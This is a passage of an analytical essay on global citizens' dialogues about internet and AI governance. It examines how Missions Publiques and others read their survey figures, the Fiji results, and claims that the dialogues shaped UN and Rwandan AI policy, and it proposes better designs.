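Missions Publiques presented the 72 per cent as the view of "citizens", but Vergne later explained that participants had rated the levels of decision-making in groups. The figure therefore seems to be a share of tables, and a table's answer can hide disagreement. If each table had five people, every table in favour of the global level was split three to two, and nobody at the other tables agreed with them, only 43 per cent of individuals would have wanted AI handled globally. The real figure was probably much higher, but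 it could still differ noticeably from 72 per cent.

The answer also doesn't show whether people wanted a global treaty, a regulator, an annual conference or something else. Vergne took the preference for global decisions as support for the Internet Governance Forum. But the forum doesn't make binding decisions, so people who wanted binding rules on AI would need a different body.

Every group of actors got at least 50 per cent support for taking part in decisions about the internet. Researchers and academics came first, at 79 per cent. Ordinary citizens got more support than national governments and companies but less than researchers, the technical community and civil society, so participants apparently trusted experts more than people like themselves. Missions Publiques described the result as a wish to give researchers "more power", but according to the transcript the question was whether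 each group should be part of the discussion and decision-making.

Support for further dialogues was higher still, with 87.1 per cent saying they should become a normal part of making decisions about the future of the internet. Vergne admitted a bias, since everyone who answered had just taken part in one. They had also been willing to give up a day or more for it. The question did not mention what the dialogues would cost or whether governments would have to follow the results, so it better measures how much people liked the event than how much authority they would give such dialogues.

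In the preliminary global results, half of participants said data was equally an opportunity and a threat, and a quarter said it was more of an opportunity. These results include no equivalent figure for AI. According to Participedia, one of the main conclusions of the final results was that participants felt they lacked the background to comment on AI, and the subject drew fewer contributions than easier ones.

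### Fiji

The University of Fiji, which organised the Fijian dialogue, recruited mainly by snowball sampling. Each member of a team of 25 students, staff and local people invited at least three people from different backgrounds and asked them to invite at least three more. The university also advertised on its website and Facebook page. It received 350 forms and selected 120 people by age, region, education, occupation, gender and ethnicity. One hundred of them attended.

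Snowball sampling reached people without internet access, whom an online advertisement would have missed. But it recruited through social networks that all began with people the university knew. Choosing a balanced 120 from the 350 could correct the proportions of young and old or town and country, though it could not add people whom nobody in those networks would have thought to give a form.

After the AI session, participants answered as follows:

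| View of AI in Fiji | Share |
|---|---|
| Equally an opportunity and a threat | 55.3% |
| More an opportunity | 20.2% |
| A threat | 18.1% |
| Neither | 3.2% |
| Remaining option | 3.2% |

These percentages fit 94 answers split 52, 19, 17, 3 and 3. The optimists outnumbered the pessimists by two, which is far too few to mean anything in a sample this size.

Another question covered specific developments. The report gives 49.5 per cent for AI widening economic divides to the point of social chaos and 41.8 per cent for daily life depending too much on AI decisions. Prasad and colleagues conclude that a large proportion of people thought of AI as a threat, which is hard to reconcile with the 18.1 per cent who called it one outright. Most participants thought that AI had about as many benefits as dangers, and people can hold that view while worrying about inequality.

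A third question asked which organisations should have to hire ethicists to advise them on major AI decisions. Of the participants, 58 per cent said yes for the United Nations, 44 per cent for national governments and 43 per cent for regional organisations. Prasad and colleagues suggest that participants saw the UN as able to make binding agreements. But the question was about who needs ethical advice, and participants could say yes whether or not they trusted the UN with AI.

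### Voting without knowing enough

Like the Danish Board of Technology before them, the organisers say their results are informed opinions and not a poll. Vergne called the results the "enlightened opinion" of citizens. But the participants said they still didn't know enough about AI, which casts doubt on how informed their opinions were. They were also younger and better educated than the general public, so other people would probably have felt even less prepared.

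Some of the answers are still useful, because some questions require less knowledge than others. A person who couldn't explain how a model learns can still reason that a few companies sell the same systems everywhere, and that one country would struggle to control them alone. The 72 per cent for the global level may reflect this reasoning, although it may also reflect a hope that someone more competent will deal with the problem. Deciding whether transparency standards should come before rules on monopolies takes much more knowledge, so policymakers should give less weight to the groups' answers on that question.

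The organisers reply that people learn from the day itself. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and a vice-president of Google, told the 2020 forum that informing the public was as valuable as collecting its opinions. Globally, 66 per cent of participants said they understood data better after the discussion, and 53.9 per cent said they would share less of it. Vergne pointed out that some people intended to share more data and others less, so participants weren't all repeating the same lesson.

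That is a fair point, but these figures are about data, not AI. People are also poor judges of how much they have learned, and a clear video can make a subject feel simple to viewers who still could not explain it. Participants may also have wanted to please the organisers, which was a risk in the American surveys of 2015 too. Those who said they would share less data may not have done so.

Self-reports can differ widely from other measures, as they did in Fiji. When the day ended, 84.8 per cent of participants said that they had definitely changed their minds about certain topics. Participants there also answered one question at both the start and the end, on whether the internet was an opportunity or a threat, and the results were similar. The share who answered "equally" went from 64 to 64.6 per cent, and the share who saw more of an opportunity rose from 20.2 to 26.3 per cent. Individual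 changes could have cancelled each other out, and people may have changed their minds about other things, such as privacy. But the organisers could have tested the AI lesson directly by asking a few factual questions about how a model learns, once before the session, once after it and once a month later.

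## Whether policymakers used the results, and the proposals for AI governance

Policymakers can receive the results of a citizens' dialogue, praise them and still do what they were going to do anyway. It therefore helps to judge policy uptake in four stages:

- Delivery: officials or negotiators receive the results.
- Acknowledgement: one of them responds in public.
- Citation: a formal decision or policy paper refers to the dialogue.
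- Change: a decision comes out differently because of it.

Organisers can manage delivery on their own. Everything after that depends on other people and is harder to prove.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

The Danish Board of Technology turned the votes into nine recommendations and launched its 2009 report in the Danish parliament on 17 November, about three weeks before COP15 opened. During the conference it held two side events, one at the official conference site and the other at Klimaforum09, a parallel "People's Climate Summit". National partners made their own plans to reach politicians at home.

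The Board wanted negotiators to know about the results and to take them into consideration. These events are evidence that the results were delivered. A side event can inform negotiators but can't make them consider the results, and three weeks before a summit most governments have already settled what they will argue for.

The 2012 edition got further. About a month after the votes, governments at COP11 in Hyderabad adopted a decision on national biodiversity plans. Paragraph 24 encourages governments and others to support "communication initiatives, such as the World Wide Views on Biodiversity" (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2012). This cites the format but none of the votes. It appears in a part about publicising the UN Decade on Biodiversity, shortly after a paragraph recommending the slogan "Living in Harmony with Nature", and delegates could have approved it without reading the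 results. A decision on the high seas could have cited the results by noting, for example, how many participants wanted a legal framework for protected areas there.

The UN climate secretariat was one of the initiators in 2015, so it was almost certain to acknowledge the results. Four days after the meetings, its head, Christiana Figueres, said the secretariat was delighted to "bring the voice of the ordinary woman and man into the climate negotiations", according to *Surprising Citizens’ Views on Climate Change*, a press release on the Bonn Sustainability Portal. The project also had the official COP21 label. The organisers launched the full report on 26 September alongside the UN General Assembly in New York, and delegates at the Bonn climate talks received it on 20 October, as IISD (2015), a news service on environmental negotiations, reported. The Bonn talks were the last negotiating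 session before Paris, so the results were delivered much better than in 2009.

But the secretariat wanted an ambitious agreement, and the votes supported one. In its press release, it announced "no difference between the so called North and South" and left out the votes on who should pay and who should inspect whom, where rich and poor countries disagreed. Acknowledging those less convenient results would have been better evidence that the secretariat was listening.

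### Why a matching treaty proves little

In December 2015 governments agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2 degrees, and most participants had wanted them to do whatever that took. The agreement doesn't show that World Wide Views influenced policy, because governments had already adopted the 2-degree limit at Cancún in 2010, five years before these participants voted.

More generally, agreement between the citizens and the negotiators does not show that the citizens influenced the outcome. The Board took its questions from the negotiators' agenda, and the booklet explained the same science that the negotiators relied on. Two groups that choose from similar options after reading similar evidence will often agree, even if neither has heard of the other.

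A mismatch between the participants' votes and a summit's outcome doesn't prove that the votes had no influence. In 2009, nearly all participants called a climate deal urgent, but COP15 ended with an accord that the conference only "took note of" rather than adopted. The votes might still have persuaded a few delegates who were then outnumbered.

Tracing influence takes a different sort of research, and the American partners planned some in 2009 with a National Science Foundation grant. They would study what the exercise led to at COP15 and in the surrounding policy debate, both directly and indirectly. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, they planned to:

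- study the policy context in several American states and foreign countries through documents and interviews;
- do "action research" at the Copenhagen conference, which means studying an effort while taking part in it;
- interview members of the US delegation afterwards;
- analyse media coverage and documents;
- ask local participants, elected officials and others for their own assessment.

This design is good for distinguishing results that delegates acknowledged from results that were only delivered, since that depends on whether delegates remember them. It is weaker for showing whether the results changed a decision, because delegates may not know what persuaded them and their governments set many of their positions. The researchers were also studying their own project. They ran the American meetings and had promised to bring citizens' views into the talks, so they had a reason to notice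 any sign of success.

### Did the 2020 dialogue enter the UN Roadmap?

Missions Publiques claims much more influence on policy for We, the Internet. Its note *The Global Citizens’ Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse* (2023) states that the UN Secretary-General's office "incorporated the Dialogue's results into its Roadmap on Digital Cooperation".

The citizens' dialogue could not have influenced the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), because the citizens did not meet until October. The road map is dated 29 May 2020, and the Secretary-General issued it on 11 June, according to the UN's web page *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*.

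The claim probably confuses the citizens' dialogue with the separate online dialogue for people who work on internet policy. The ISOC Switzerland Chapter, whose board members took part, confirms that the second dialogue took place on 5 and 6 June. That was a week after the date on the Roadmap, so it is unlikely to have informed the Roadmap either. In its consultations, the UN had by then contacted over 300 organisations besides its member states, and some of Missions Publiques' earlier work may have reached it that way, but the claim is about the 2020 results.

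More than 200 participants in the June dialogue compared three models that a UN panel had proposed in 2019 for organising international cooperation on digital issues. Their recommendations went to the German foreign ministry, according to Missions Publiques' *Crossed interview*. Germany and the United Arab Emirates were leading the follow-up to the panel's proposals. The two governments' *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), a draft dated 20 July, lists the dialogue among its consultations.

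An official paper cites an event that Missions Publiques ran, but no ordinary citizens took part in it. Tazi (2021), a manager at Missions Publiques, pointed this out at the time in *Internet governance with and for citizens*, praising the June dialogue for feeding global discussions but adding that "the voices of one main actor were missing: that of global citizens."

At the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, Vergne put the June dialogue's recommendations next to the headings of the options paper and asked the audience to guess which was which. He took the resemblance as proof that such discussions can be valuable to global governance. However, the participants had assessed the same three models as everyone else. The governments had also received more than 30 written contributions and held several other consultations, and they noted that support for the winning model, a stronger Internet Governance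 Forum, had started to emerge in Berlin in 2019. As with Paris, it is unclear whether the dialogue influenced the paper or repeated what most people in the field already thought.

At the same session, according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, Simon Kreye of the German foreign office promised to use the citizens' October results in the European debate on disinformation. He said he had not expected participants to choose education as the best remedy, because it seemed "too soft", but that his ministry was already running education programmes of this kind abroad. Participants also thought companies should take part in decisions without leading them, and a Facebook representative said this fitted the company's approach.

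Namibia's information minister publicly promised to consider the results, according to Missions Publiques. In Pakistan, a minister attended and backed a large participatory process. The Russian organiser presented the country's results to members of parliament in February 2021. A year after the October dialogue, the project's session at the 2021 Internet Governance Forum opened with three people in the room and three online, after trouble with the meeting link.

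The AI results were also hard to use. According to Missions Publiques, participants' two main recommendations were to hold more dialogues about AI and to govern it in a way that would "forget no one" and involve citizens. Almost any government could say it agrees with these, and nobody could show that it had ignored them. If participants had voted for a specific rule, such as outside audits of systems that screen job applicants, researchers could at least have checked whether later laws included it.

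### Rwanda's AI policy

Missions Publiques also says its Rwandan partnership played "a pivotal role" in shaping a national policy on AI and contributed to a national startup act. This claim is more plausible, because the dialogue took place when the government could have used a good proposal. Each country could add a national topic to the 2020 programme, and the Rwandan organisers chose these two policies because both were already in preparation, as Missions Publiques' *In Rwanda, the Citizens’ Dialogue is part of IGF 2020* explains. The government also brought in outside help on AI in 2020–2021 from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020).

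Rwandan sources don't confirm that the dialogue's results reached the country's AI policy. The ICT ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy for the Republic of Rwanda* (2023) credits the ministry and the utilities regulator, with support from a German development agency programme, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Rwanda, and The Future Society. The ministry's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Background*, gives the same list. Neither credits Missions Publiques or the dialogue. The policy was approved in April 2023, two and a half years after the dialogue, according to the International Science Council (2026).

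The dialogue could still have contributed, since credits usually list the institutions that drafted a policy and leave out those they consulted. But "pivotal" is a strong word for an event the government doesn't mention there. To support the claim, Missions Publiques would need to point to something in the policy that came from the participants, and ideally to an earlier draft without it.

The startup act had many other contributors. The Innovation for Policy Foundation's *National Process* describes online and in-person consultations on the act with "hundreds of entrepreneurs, citizens and experts".

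### Citizen panels inside the Internet Governance Forum

At the 2020 session, Livia Walpen of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications made the most modest proposal for holding such dialogues regularly. She accepted that a worldwide dialogue every year was unrealistic. She suggested starting with a representative group of citizens from different countries in all regions, who would meet every year and give their views on the forum's main themes, which could include AI.

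This would be much cheaper than meetings in 70 countries. It would also keep up with AI, since a panel that meets every year can return to a question when the technology has changed. Its weakness is that the panel would advise a forum that can itself only advise. The German and Emirati governments wrote that relevant discussions there "rarely find their way into the policy making process", and nobody they consulted wanted the forum to negotiate treaties. Their proposals for including more people covered travel funds, online access and fair representation of stakeholder groups, but not a panel of ordinary citizens.

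In 2021 Vergne said the larger aim was for citizens' dialogues to become a normal part of governing the internet by 2026. Tazi had announced a global dialogue on encryption as the next step, but by 2023 Missions Publiques had chosen a different subject.

### The 2023 plan for AI and metaverses

The new plan treated the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds, as a way into wider questions about the internet. AI was one of four core issues, along with access, governance and sustainability. The schedule was ambitious:

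| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Launch of the new cycle |
| October 2023 | Pilots in five countries, one per continent |
| October 2023 | Pilot results and global launch at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto |
| June 2024 | Dialogues in about 70 countries |
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Presentation of the results to policymakers |

"Ambassadors" from the local dialogues would then meet at the regional or global level to combine their results. Missions Publiques hoped to connect this process to the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 or the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society.

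The plan was behind schedule by the time of the Kyoto session. The organisers used the session to ask the audience what the next dialogue should discuss and whether every country should discuss the same topic, rather than to present pilot results, according to the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Let’s design the next Global Dialogue on Ai & Metaverses* (2023). Vergne ended the session by inviting people to help make the dialogue happen. He described a global gathering of participants as a dream that would need "stronger infrastructure".

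At the same session Vergne presented an example that policymakers had made more use of. In early 2023 the European Commission brought together about 150 randomly selected Europeans for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds, and Missions Publiques helped design and run the panel. The Commission then listed the panel's guiding principles in its official policy paper on the subject, so this time policymakers cited the content of the deliberation. Vergne attributed the difference to who had started the process. In 2020 the organisers had worked from the bottom up and tried to interest policymakers afterwards, whereas the Commission had asked for advice on a policy it was already writing.

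That explanation is convincing, but a body that commissions a panel also chooses the question, and principles such as inclusion or safety are easy to adopt. The Commission's list shows that it read the panel's work, but not whether it would have written a different policy without that work.

### Seventy meetings or one panel of 100

The main alternative is to put about 100 people from around the world on a single panel. The Global Assembly did this in 2021 for COP26, the climate conference in Glasgow. It chose its members by a lottery weighted by population and brought them together online over several weeks. The Innovation for Policy Foundation helped initiate it.

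A panel like this has the advantages of a citizens' assembly, and its members also hear directly from people in other countries. It needs only one set of organisers and is cheaper than holding dialogues in many countries. Dialogues in 70 countries would cost 2.1 to 7 million euros before any central costs, based on da Silva's figures for the cost of a meeting.

But a panel of 100 people cannot show what individual countries think. In a lottery weighted by population, Fiji would have roughly a one-in-90 chance of getting a member, and all of Europe would have about nine members. A national dialogue gives a politician the views of 100 of their own citizens, which are probably harder to dismiss than those of a panel that includes no one from their country. The ambassadors in the 2023 plan were an attempt to get the benefits of both, though the outcome would depend on how the organisers chose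 them. If the ambassadors were whoever volunteered at each table, the most confident speakers would represent everyone else.

### Keeping up with AI

The first World Wide Views took nearly two years from idea to vote. AI changes much more in two years than climate science does. The plan already looked dated by the Kyoto session, four months after the 2023 launch. None of its five sample questions mentioned AI, and one asked what makes for "a joyful and fulfilling experience in the Metaverse". At the end of the session, an organiser remarked that the participants had been talking about AI the whole time.

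Missions Publiques says its partners in 70 countries are ready and could start quickly. Using an existing network would save the year or so that the Danish Board of Technology spent looking for partners. But in the same document, Missions Publiques asks new partners to help with fundraising, and without money the partners can't book rooms or recruit participants. Vergne also suggested using AI to analyse what participants say, which would speed up the reporting, although most of the delay comes before the meetings.

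Missions Publiques also argues for consulting people early, while their views can still affect how a technology develops. But nobody knows much about the technology at that point. The 2020 participants thought that companies and governments also knew too little about AI. That makes citizens' lack of knowledge a weaker reason to exclude them, but it also means that early votes go out of date sooner.

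Better questions would help more. Vergne said that dialogues work best when they ask people to settle a trade-off, and some trade-offs last longer than any particular product. One of the 2020 exercises placed AI between the statements that it serves those who seek profit and power and that it uses data for the common good, which called for a prediction more than a choice. A speaker in Kyoto gave a better example. If a few companies own the most powerful models, governments have fewer systems to regulate, but those companies gain a lot of power. Open models spread that power more widely, but anyone can remove their safeguards. People could answer a question about this trade-off in 2023 and again in 2026, and a change in their answers would be informative.

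More time would also help, as Missions Publiques concluded from the 2020 dialogues. Raashi Saxena, who organised the Indian dialogues, said in Kyoto that people in India were not used to discussing these topics at length and might have done better with storytelling. Longer meetings and local formats would make participants better informed, but would also slow the project and make countries harder to compare.

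### Who would receive the results?

The climate votes had one obvious destination, whereas the 2023 plan listed the Summit of the Future, the Internet Governance Forum, the World Economic Forum and "any other relevant policy arenas". With so many options, organisers can always deliver the results somewhere, but no particular institution has to respond. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, would be a more natural audience for a new citizens' dialogue. But governments go there to exchange views, so there is no treaty text for a vote to change.

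The Rwandan organisers had a more promising approach. Organisers can tie a dialogue to whatever law or policy their own government is drafting, so it doesn't need a global negotiation. But if 70 countries discussed 70 different bills, their results could not be compared or combined into a world result. In Kyoto, a South African member of parliament argued for the same content everywhere, and one of the organisers took this as a reason to agree on general terms and adapt a particular topic to each country. Participants could discuss a few common questions in the morning and a national bill in the afternoon, with someone from the ministry in the room who has agreed in advance to reply.
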